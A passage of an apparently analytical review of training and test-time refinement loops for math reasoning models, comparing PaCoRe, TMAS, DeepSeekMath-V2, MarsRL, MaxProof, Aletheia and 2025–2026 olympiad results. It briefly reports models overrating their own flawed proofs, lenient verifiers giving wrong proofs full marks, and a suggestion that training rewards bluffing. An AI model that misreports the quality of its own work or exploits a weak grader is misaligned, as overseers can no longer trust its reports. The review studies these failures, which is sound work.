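In a second experiment, single-answer training did not harm aggregation by Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the same model that Venkatraman and colleagues had trained. After one round, the model with single-answer training averaged 58.8% accuracy on three contests, compared with 51.4% for the untrained model and 61.4% for ParaGator. However, the round added 4.6 points after single-answer training, compared with 6.8 for the untrained model. The two studies used different training problems, and harm that builds up over ten rounds may not appear after one. Single-answer training can therefore weaken a loop but doesn't always do so.

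### How PaCoRe learns to combine conclusions

Hu and colleagues chose training problems that were hard to solve by voting. Their starting model, which already had single-answer training, wrote 24 solutions to each problem, and a program kept only the conclusions. In each training step, the model received a problem with 16 to 24 of these conclusions and earned a reward for a new, correct solution. Mathematics problems stayed in the set only if one to eight of the 24 conclusions were correct, because on easier problems the model could have earned the reward by copying the most common answer. After 250 steps, Hu and colleagues removed the problems that the partly trained model always or never solved, then trained it for another 450 steps.

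The clearest evidence that this training matters comes from programming. On LiveCodeBench, extra parallel attempts did not help the starting model, but the trained model's score rose from 75.8% at the low budget to 78.2% at the high one. In mathematics, models can make some use of conclusions without this training. The untrained 30B model in the twenty-round comparison more than doubled its accuracy in its first PaCoRe round, although its accuracy soon levelled off.

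Hu and colleagues also found that, during training, the model became more likely to find the correct answer when every conclusion in its prompt was wrong. They interpret this as the model learning to build correct solutions from faulty evidence. If they are right, training could push accuracy past the pass@N of the first attempts. But the model may instead have become better at solving these problems from scratch. A control that gives the model no conclusions would distinguish between these explanations. Farmanfarmaian ran such a control on a different model and found that fresh attempts did better than aggregating four wrong ones.

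Another PaCoRe ablation varied the training rather than the procedure, by changing the number of conclusions in each prompt. Accuracy on HMMT ranged from 83.6% with four conclusions to 85.2% with a random number between 8 and 16, a difference of about half a problem.

The choice of training problems may also account for some of PaCoRe's gains. When Hu and colleagues trained a 30B model on the same problems using ordinary single-answer training, its accuracy rose from 81.4% to 83.2% on AIME and from 66.0% to 74.0% on LiveCodeBench.

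### The hybrid reward in TMAS

In TMAS, the solver must also use a bank of partial results and sometimes look for a strategy that no earlier attempt has tried. Wu and colleagues trained the 4B model for 190 steps with three kinds of prompt, each with its own reward.

About 2,200 prompts contained a plain problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Another 1,600 also contained earlier attempts. The model answered each of these 16 times, eight times with the bank and eight times without it. Wrong answers still earned −1 and correct answers without the bank earned 1, but a correct answer with the bank earned

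$$1 + 0.6\,(1-p_{\text{base}}),$$

where *p*<sub>base</sub> is the share of correct answers among the eight attempts without the bank. If two of those eight are correct, each correct answer with the bank earns 1.45. The bonus is largest when the earlier attempts alone are of little help, but it goes to any correct attempt that had the bank in its prompt, whether or not the attempt used it.

The remaining 600 prompts listed strategies that earlier attempts had used.

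| | New strategy | Repeated strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong answer | −0.5 | −1.0 |

These rewards strongly favor new strategies. A repeated strategy that succeeds 40% of the time has an expected reward of −0.52 (0.4 × 0.2 − 0.6 × 1), slightly below the −0.5 for a new strategy that never succeeds.

The next table compares the untrained 4B model with two trained versions, one trained with rewards only for correct answers and one with the full hybrid reward. All three ran in TMAS on the same two sets of hard problems as before.

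| Test and training | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 7 | Round 11 | Round 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, none | 5.7% | 6.6% | 17.1% | 14.4% | 17.1% |
| Olympiad, correctness only | 8.3% | 14.4% | 26.8% | 28.8% | 30.2% |
| Olympiad, hybrid | 8.2% | 15.4% | 29.5% | 29.2% | 30.9% |
| HLE, none | 12.8% | 15.8% | 17.1% | 17.2% | 17.4% |
| HLE, correctness only | 15.8% | 18.8% | 22.3% | 24.4% | 21.8% |
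| HLE, hybrid | 16.2% | 24.2% | 25.5% | 26.3% | 28.2% |

On the olympiad problems, hybrid training added 2.5 points in round 0 and 13.8 in round 19, so most of its benefit appeared after round 0. The trained system gained 21.3 points by round 7 but only 1.4 in the next twelve rounds, although Wu and colleagues describe it as improving without obvious saturation. The untrained model had also reached its final score by round 7, so training raised the plateau without delaying it.

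Training on correctness alone, without the special rewards, produced nearly all of that improvement. It finished within a point of the hybrid, a gap far smaller than the noise in a single run on 50 problems. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that single-answer training usually made RSA worse, although TMAS also has a verifier and the two studies started from different 4B models.

The case for the hybrid reward depends on the HLE problems. With correctness-only training, accuracy peaked at 24.4% in round 11 and then fell to 21.8%, while the hybrid version rose to 28.2%. But the hybrid's score depended heavily on when training stopped. Its round-19 accuracy was 16.9% after 100 steps, 19.6% after 140 and 28.2% after 190. The last 50 steps raised it by 8.6 points, more than the 6.4-point gap between the two kinds of training. Wu and colleagues report the correctness-only version's accuracy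 only after 190 steps, so we can't tell whether it was also lower earlier in training. The hybrid version also adds both special rewards at once, so the comparison doesn't show which one helped.

On the full IMO-AnswerBench, the 4B model's accuracy rose from 53.5% to 73.5% with hybrid training and TMAS together. The 53.5% is for single attempts by the untrained model, so the 20-point gain combines the effects of training, the loop and the extra compute. A majority vote by the trained model would help separate these effects, but the published votes come from the untrained model.

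### Training the prover and the verifier together

TMAS has no reward that trains the verifier, and after training, the verifier's scores still did not identify unsolved problems. Rewarding the final answer is also too weak for written proofs, because a correct answer can follow from faulty reasoning and many problems ask only for a proof. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained a verifier first and used its scores to reward the prover. The resulting model reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 IMO problems.

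Mathematicians scored a set of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier's reward was higher the closer its score was to theirs. But a verifier can give a flawed proof the right score while describing an error that isn't there, and a solver acting on that report in a refinement loop would rewrite a sound step. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the reported errors were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The meta-verifier's ratings were part of the reward and also the measure of progress, so the rise may overstate the improvement.

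The prover writes a proof followed by its own assessment, which includes a score. Its reward, provided that it follows the required format, is

$$0.76 \times \text{proof score} + 0.24 \times \text{accuracy of own score} \times \text{quality of assessment}.$$

The prover receives a reward of 0.24 for a worthless proof if it scores the proof 0 and explains the error well, but nothing if it claims full marks. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives a reward of 1. Before this training, the model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. In a refinement loop, an honest assessment identifies errors for the next attempt to fix.

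Training then alternated between the prover and the verifier. Each improved prover wrote proofs whose errors were harder to spot, and Shao and colleagues used these proofs to train the next verifier. The model labeled each proof by checking it many times and then checking whether the errors it had reported were real. In the last two cycles, these labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues found that the labels agreed well with expert judgments. But a proof counted as correct if no check found a real error, so a flawed proof would have entered the training data as correct if the model missed its flaws every time.

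On 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, average proof scores rose substantially as the limit on successive attempts increased from one to eight. The system's own verifier graded these proofs, so errors it can't detect would not have lowered the scores. Shao and colleagues also did not test the model over the same rounds before joint training. Their results show that a jointly trained model improves with refinement, as scored by its own verifier, but not how much of the improvement is due to the training.

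### Better solving or better refining?

*MarsRL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-30B as a solver, verifier and corrector, which allows a before-and-after comparison on final-answer problems. If the three roles shared one reward for the loop's final answer, training could reinforce mistakes. For example, a verifier that wrongly rejected a correct solution would still be rewarded if the corrector restored the same answer. *MarsRL* therefore rewards each role separately, the verifier for a correct verdict and the solver and corrector for a correct answer.

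The table gives accuracy on AIME 2025 and on BeyondAIME, a harder set, averaged over 32 runs.

| Roles trained | AIME, solver alone | AIME, loop | BeyondAIME, solver alone | BeyondAIME, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 85.6% | 64.9% | 63.3% |
| Solver | 89.5% | 90.8% | 67.3% | 66.0% |
| Verifier and corrector | 90.4% | 91.7% | 69.0% | 71.1% |
| All three | 91.1% | 93.3% | 70.2% | 73.8% |

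Before training, the loop did slightly worse than the solver alone. After training in all three roles, the loop scored 2.2 points higher than the solver alone on AIME and 3.6 points higher on BeyondAIME. The solver alone also improved by about 5 points on each test, so at least half of the loop's total improvement could come from better first attempts.

The solver, checker and corrector share one set of weights, so it is hard to train one without changing the others. Training on checking and correcting improved the solver more than training on solving did, and lengthened its responses from 19,000 to 28,000 tokens. Training a model only to refine may therefore also make it a better solver.

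Liu and colleagues partly avoided this problem by pairing the trained verifier and corrector with solvers they had not trained. On BeyondAIME, accuracy rose from 64.9% to 71.6% with the original Qwen3-30B as solver, from 70.6% to 73.3% with Qwen3-235B, and from 71.3% to 74.1% with DeepSeek V3.1. The first attempts were the same with and without the loop, so the gains came from the later steps. The corrector could still be solving the problem afresh, which may explain most of the first gain, since the trained model scores 70.2% on its own. With the two larger solvers, however, the loop beat both the solver and the trained model alone by more than 2 points. This is better evidence that checking and correction help, but it covers only the loop's final score, not its accuracy after each round.

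In *Advancing the Pareto Frontier of Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Path Plan Aggregation*, Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2025) trained one component to write several short plans and another to choose among the resulting solutions. The solver that carried out the plans kept its original weights. Three plans gave higher average accuracy than eight direct attempts with the same trained selector, and used 47% to 54% fewer output tokens. The gain did not come from training the solver, although a good plan can contain part of the solution. The method has only one round of attempts, so it shows that training can make parallel attempts more useful, but not that it can do the same for later rounds.

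Researchers could separate the two effects over many rounds by having the trained and untrained models each write a set of first attempts and then each refine both sets. If the trained model improved the same first attempts more than the untrained model did, it would be better at the later rounds. The trained model should also solve the problems from scratch with the same compute, because a model that has only become a better solver could produce the same gain by ignoring the earlier attempts.

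## Proof-writing pipelines and the olympiads of 2025 and 2026

In a system that competes on olympiad proofs, the solver has to find a complete argument, the verifier has to judge it without a reference solution, and the system has to choose one proof to submit. Published systems usually differ in model, training, budget and marking, so the clearest evidence of a refinement loop's effect comes from developers who report scores for the same model with and without it.

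### Five of six problems at the 2025 IMO

In 2025, Huang and Yang, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, ran a verify-refine loop on that year's IMO problems, which models released before the contest could not have seen in training. The pipeline accepts a proof after it passes five checks in a row and ends a run after ten rejections in a row. It can then start again from the problem alone.

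The pipeline solved five of the six problems, worth 35 of the 42 points, whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. Choosing the best of 32 separate attempts had earned these models 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% of the points, or about 13, 9 and 16 points. *MathArena* also found that models scored below 40% on the 2025 IMO.

Both sides used the same models, so a better model can't explain the gain. But the loop had a far larger compute budget. Dang and colleagues describe runs of around 20 rounds, repeated up to 100 times, which adds up to thousands of calls per problem. Selecting from 32 attempts is a weak baseline for a system of that size.

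*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) used more equal budgets on the same six problems, with five trials per problem. It compared a single long response, a vote over separate solutions, repeated reflection on one solution, and a method combining parallel attempts with refinement. The vote used 15 solutions per trial to match the combined method's token budget. Voting doesn't work on the second problem, which requires only a proof, so the fairest comparison uses the other five.

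| Method | Trials solved, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Single response | 8 |
| Majority vote | 12 |
| Repeated reflection | 14 |
| Combined method, model as judge | 16 |
| Combined method, human as judge | 18 |

The order matches the idea that parallel attempts and refinement each help, and that better judging would help further. But each method ranked above voting beat the one below it by only two trials, and the trials cover just five problems. No method solved the contest's sixth problem in any trial, even with a human judge.

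Huang and Yang's pipeline did much worse when Luong and colleagues ran it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 30 Advanced problems of IMO-ProofBench, where human experts gave it 24.8% of the points. If the pipeline had a 25% chance of solving any given problem, it would solve five or more out of six only about once in 200 contests, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. It lost some of the points because its verifier accepted flawed proofs. Its results, like those of some other systems, also varied so much between types of problem that Luong and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that a system does well on familiar problems and worse on new ones.

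### Scores, markers and costs on the Advanced proofs

Several other systems have scores on the same 30 problems. In the table, the call counts are upper limits, and a dash marks a missing estimate.

| System | Score | Marked by | Calls per problem | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Yang, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.8% | Experts | 6,000 | $372 (limit $1,920) |
| Dang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | Automatic grader, with an expert check | – | $41 |
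| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 61.9% | Reported by its developers | 65,536 | Limit over $3,000 |
| Gemini Deep Think, July 2025 | 65.7% | Experts | – | – |
| Dang and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro | 67.1% | Automatic grader, with an expert check | – | $31 |
| Dang and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.6% | Automatic grader | – | $9 |
| Aletheia, January 2026 model | 93% | Experts | – | – |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because both pipelines used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Expert markers gave the pipeline by Dang and colleagues, which tests doubtful claims in fresh contexts, more than twice the score of the older one, and it cost about a ninth as much.

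Differences among the other rows reflect the models as well as the loops. The 87.6% score is also less reliable than the scores around it because it was only marked automatically. Expert and automatic marks agreed well for this pipeline with the two earlier models, but differed by about 15 points for Deep Think.

Dang and colleagues calculated the $1,920 upper limit on the cost of Huang and Yang's pipeline from 100 runs, 30 rounds per run, two calls per round and 32,000 tokens per call, at $10 per million tokens. Most problems needed less, and they estimated the actual cost at $372.

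For DeepSeekMath-V2, the system by Shao and colleagues, only an upper limit on cost is available. Its loop keeps 64 proofs, checks each one 64 times and runs for up to 16 rounds, for a maximum of 65,536 checks. At 128,000 tokens each, these checks would use more than 8 billion tokens and cost $3,000 per problem. Comparing this limit with the $31 that Dang and colleagues actually spent makes their pipeline look about 100 times cheaper. If DeepSeekMath-V2 used the same fraction of its limit as Huang and Yang's pipeline did, it would cost about $580 per problem, or 19 times as much as Dang and colleagues' pipeline.

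Changing the model in Dang and colleagues' pipeline had a much clearer effect than changing the pipeline's width or depth. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the score by more than 32 points and cut the cost from $41 to $9. The cost probably fell partly because the pipeline stops once a proof passes three checks, which a stronger model achieves sooner.

Dang and colleagues used a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash, to vary the pipeline's width (the number of parallel solvers) and depth (the maximum number of passes through its claim-testing stage). With four solvers, the pipeline scored 52.4% with one pass, 58.1% with three and 47.6% with six. With three passes, it scored 59.6% with two solvers, 58.1% with four and 60.5% with eight. Scores for this model vary by about 5 points from run to run, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 7 points.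 None of these differences is clearly more than noise. Any further gains from extra depth or width at this size are too small to detect with 30 problems.

The loop still raised scores substantially for other strong models of early 2026. Claude 4.6 Opus scored 23.8% in a single call and 85.7% in the pipeline, while DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 15.2% to 66.7%. In both comparisons, the proofs were graded automatically and the pipeline used far more compute than the single call.

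### SU-01 and MaxProof

A small model can match the large models of 2025 if it is trained to write proofs. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained SU-01, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Its training included writing, checking and repairing proofs, followed by 200 steps of reinforcement learning. At test time, it uses a loop modelled on Huang and Yang's.

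*MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of loop for a larger model, MiniMax-M3. The loop is a search inspired by evolution, in which a population of proofs competes and produces new versions.

1. M3 writes 32 proofs from the problem alone.
2. It checks each proof four times, and the lowest of the four scores counts. It also summarises each proof's approach and main flaw.
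3. In each round, a program selects the four highest-scoring imperfect proofs, leaving out near-duplicates.
4. M3 writes two new versions of each. A "patch" repairs the listed errors and keeps the rest, while a "rewrite" treats the errors as a sign that the approach is stuck and looks for another route.
5. The loop stops when two proofs have full marks, or after ten rounds.
6. The four best proofs meet in a tournament, in which M3 votes three times on which of two proofs is more correct. The winner is the submission.

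The low score in step 2 protects the search from flawed proofs that pass one check by luck. In an earlier training run, the verifier used in training gave full marks to all 30 proofs in a sample, but an independent judge found only 17% of them correct. A complete search takes just under 700 model calls per problem: 112 to write proofs, 448 to check them, 112 to summarise them and between 9 and 18 for the tournament.

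| System and test | Without the loop | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| SU-01, IMO-ProofBench | 57.6% | 70.2% |
| SU-01, IMO 2025 | Above the bronze line | 35 of 42 |
| SU-01, USAMO 2026 | Above the bronze line | 35 of 42 |
| M3 with MaxProof, IMO 2025 | 27 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| M3 with MaxProof, USAMO 2026 | 26 of 42 | 36 of 42 |

The USAMO, the United States olympiad, also has six proof problems worth 7 points each. On the 2026 paper, SU-01 scored 35 points, equalling the best score among 340 human contestants and beating the gold-medal line of 25 by 10. M3 was already one point above that line without MaxProof.

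SU-01 scored 70.2% on IMO-ProofBench as a whole, so its result doesn't belong in the earlier table, which covers only the Advanced set. Including the easier Basic set raises scores considerably. Deep Think scored 65.7% on the Advanced problems and 89.0% on the Basic ones, for an average of 77%.

MaxProof's published template for the verifier's prompt has a place for a reference solution, which a contestant would not have, but in the description of the algorithm, the verifier receives only the problem and the proof. If the verifier saw reference solutions during the two contests, its scores would have guided the search better than they could on a new problem.

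### What MaxProof gained in each round

Chen and colleagues published the best score in the population for every problem and round. Adding these up gives a curve for each contest.

| Round | IMO 2025 | USAMO 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 36 |
| 1 | 32 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 36 |
| 4 | 34 | 36 |
| 8 | 34 | 40 |
| 10 | 35 | 40 |
| Submitted proofs | 35 | 36 |

On the IMO problems, refinement added 11 points, 8 of them in the first round. On the USAMO problems, the first 32 proofs already included ones worth 36 points, the same as the final submissions, so M3's gain from 26 to 36 points could have come entirely from writing 32 proofs and choosing well among them. Chen and colleagues argue that sampling 32 proofs would add far less than 10 points, but that is hard to reconcile with their own scores.

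The scores are not fully consistent. The best of 32 proofs should score at least as well as a typical single attempt, yet the IMO total in round 0 is 24, compared with 27 for M3 alone, probably because the two were marked differently. According to the notes on individual problems, the sixth USAMO problem reached full marks in round 4, but the list of scores gives it full marks from the start. If the notes are right, refinement contributed to the USAMO result as well.

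Where the notes record which kind of revision worked, early gains came from patches and late ones from rewrites. On the first IMO problem, patches filled in an induction step that the proof had only sketched, and the score rose from 5 to 7 in round 4. The fourth IMO problem stayed at 6 for eight rounds until a rewrite introduced a different combinatorial argument. The second USAMO problem stayed at 2 through round 7, then rose to 6 after a rewrite. A score can therefore stay flat for many rounds and still rise if the loop keeps producing new approaches, though two problems are too few to show how often this happens.

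The jump on the second USAMO problem did not help, because the tournament selected a proof worth 2 points, apparently for its style. This selection mistake lost 4 points, more than any other. Further rounds can thus improve the population without improving the answer the system returns.

The system also used some rounds to confirm a result. The third IMO problem had a proof with full marks after round 1, but the search continued until it produced a second one in round 9. The search on the fifth problem reached full marks in round 1 and stopped in round 7. An expert review found that all the submitted proofs with full marks were complete and correct, so the caution may have been worthwhile. Because of these extra rounds, the number of rounds a system runs can overstate the number it needs to find a proof.

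The pipeline scored zero on the sixth IMO problem in every round. None of the 32 first attempts or the later rewrites contained a workable idea, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a limit of the model.

### How the Deep Think curve flattened and moved

The clearest curve of proof scores against compute comes from Google DeepMind. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Gemini Deep Think, which follows several lines of thought in parallel before it answers. This design let them vary compute without changing the model. At each level of compute, they ran it once on each of the 30 Advanced problems, without tools, and human experts marked the proofs.

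Scores rose substantially as compute increased by several orders of magnitude, then leveled off. The paper's text doesn't include the score at which they did. The closest published figure is the 65.7% that Luong and colleagues reported for the version that reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, but they don't link it to a point on the curve of scores against compute.

Luong and Mirrokni (2026) report in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* that the January 2026 version needed only about a hundredth of the compute to match the earlier version's scores, and that it reached about 90% at its largest budget. A plateau on such a curve therefore applies only to one model and its method, and may not hold for the next release. The curve can't show which changes mattered, because the developers mention both the earlier recipes and several new technical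 improvements.

Aletheia adds a verify-refine loop to Deep Think. A generator writes a solution and a verifier judges it. A reviser fixes solutions that need only small repairs, but if the verifier finds a critical flaw, the generator starts again. The loop ends when the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches a preset limit. Aletheia scored 93% on the Advanced problems, higher than Deep Think scored with the same underlying model at any compute level tested, including levels above Aletheia's. With a newer model from February 2026, Aletheia scored 95%.

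Aletheia returned solutions to 29 of the 30 problems and scored 96% on those 29. It returned no solution to the remaining problem instead of submitting a doubtful proof, which is useful when an expert has to read everything the system returns.

These scores are too close to the maximum to rank the systems. The difference between 90% and 93% is about 6 points out of 210, less than one problem is worth. With 30 problems and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error can be as high as 5.5 percentage points. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that because the systems attempted the same problems, but each had only one run. The evidence that the newer Deep Think is more efficient is much stronger, because a hundredfold saving doesn't depend on one or two problems.

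### Fewer rounds, or rounds inside one run?

Stronger models need less help from a loop to reach a given score. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 scored 90.85% on IMO-ProofBench in single attempts, compared with 75.71% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 67.40% for M3. SU-01 reached 70.2% with its loop, about 20 points below GPT-5.5. That gap is large, although another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, marked GPT-5.5's proofs, and the markers and model versions differ between the two studies. Chen and colleagues also report that GPT-5.5 can solve some problems in one attempt with short proofs, while M3 needs several rounds and long case analyses.

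A single attempt can also use far more tokens in 2026 than it could in 2025. Huang and Yang's pipeline, as Luong and colleagues ran it, allowed 32,000 thinking tokens per call. M3 could write up to 256,000 tokens per response in the contests, as much as eight such calls, and 512,000 in the single-attempt tests. SU-01's reasoning can run to more than 100,000 tokens. With that many tokens, a model can draft a proof, find an error and start again, work that would take several rounds in a refinement loop. Deep Think also explores ideas in parallel before returning one answer.

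The number of visible rounds no longer measures how much a model has revised its work. A model that solves a problem in one call may have needed no revision, or it may have done all its revision before answering. Token counts would help tell these cases apart, but the developers of the strongest systems rarely publish them.

The results so far suggest that an outer loop brings gains beyond those from revision inside a call. M3 gained 8 and 10 points from MaxProof, although its single attempts could already be very long, and Aletheia did better than Deep Think even when Deep Think used more compute. Feng and colleagues found that when a model checks a finished solution separately from the reasoning that produced it, it identifies errors it had overlooked. They suggest this may be because training rewards guessing or bluffing, or because a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look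 better supported than it is.

A direct test would give one model the same total number of tokens in a single run, in many separate attempts, and in a loop with fresh checks. The comparison of Aletheia with Deep Think comes closest, but Feng and colleagues could not control Aletheia's compute exactly, because the number of steps depends on the verifier's output. Scores on olympiad problems are also already so high that there is little room for any of the three methods to outperform the others.

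### Full marks at the 2026 IMO

In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their AI systems had scored 42 out of 42 at that year's IMO, as the news agency AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Chen's report of the first perfect score is about the system from Xiaohongshu, which runs the RedNote app. The compute used for the two results is undisclosed, so the results don't show whether the systems needed many rounds, many parallel attempts or neither.

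The best-documented loop at the 2026 contest was Moshkov and colleagues' open system, which uses a panel of verifiers. The official markers gave it 30 points, below the two perfect scores, but the difference can't show the effect of the loops because the models also differ.

A perfect score shows that a system can write six complete proofs for new olympiad problems, but it is weaker evidence that the system is reliable. A system with a 61% chance of full marks on each problem, independently of the others, will still score 42 in about one contest out of twenty. At 89%, it will do so about half the time. News coverage also favors the systems that succeed. If ten systems each have a 75% chance on every problem, each has only an 18% chance of scoring 42, but the chance that at least one does is 86%.

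The rules for retries matter just as much. The software company Cline ran several models on the 2026 problems and reported the results in *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents*. It made several attempts with each model and kept the best score on each problem. The price in the title covers only the best run, not the other attempts. A model with a 50% chance of solving each of the six problems has a 1.6% chance of full marks in one attempt at the whole paper, but a 68% chance if it makes four attempts and the best result for each problem counts. Cline warns that changes to prompts, retries and problems with model providers can shift such scores.

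Selecting the best attempt at each problem also requires someone to mark every attempt. A system competing under normal conditions has to choose its own submission, and it can choose badly, as MaxProof did when it lost 4 points on one USAMO problem. A score built from the best attempts is closer to pass@N than to the accuracy a user would get.

A contest also can't measure improvement beyond full marks. A system with a 90% chance of solving each problem has a 53% chance of a perfect paper, and one with a 99% chance per problem has a 94% chance. If both score 42, their results look the same, although the first fails ten times as often on each problem. Likewise, adding rounds to a system that already scores 42 can't raise its score, even if the extra rounds make it more reliable or would help on harder problems.

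Scores on the 2025 contest levelled off in a similar way, one problem lower. Huang and Yang's pipeline, the July version of Deep Think, SU-01 and M3 with MaxProof differ widely in size and method, yet all solved five problems or scored 35 points. Deep Think and MaxProof both failed on the sixth problem, and so did every method in *Extending Test-Time Scaling*. Much of this apparent ceiling for refinement loops comes from that one very hard problem. The January version of Deep Think later solved that problem with simple prompts and a very large amount of compute. By then the problem had been public for six months, so Feng and colleagues don't claim that the model had never seen it.

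Scores on harder tests are still low enough to show the effect of extra compute. In Luong and Mirrokni's chart, the January version of Deep Think rose unevenly from 0% to about 38% as compute increased on FutureMath Basic, Google DeepMind's internal set of PhD-level exercises. Aletheia scored about 46%. It returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the exercises, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct. Mathematicians who examined Deep Think's work found that mistakes and invented facts limited it on longer arguments. Feng and colleagues concluded that more test-time compute would not be enough for research problems, and turned to tools such as literature search.
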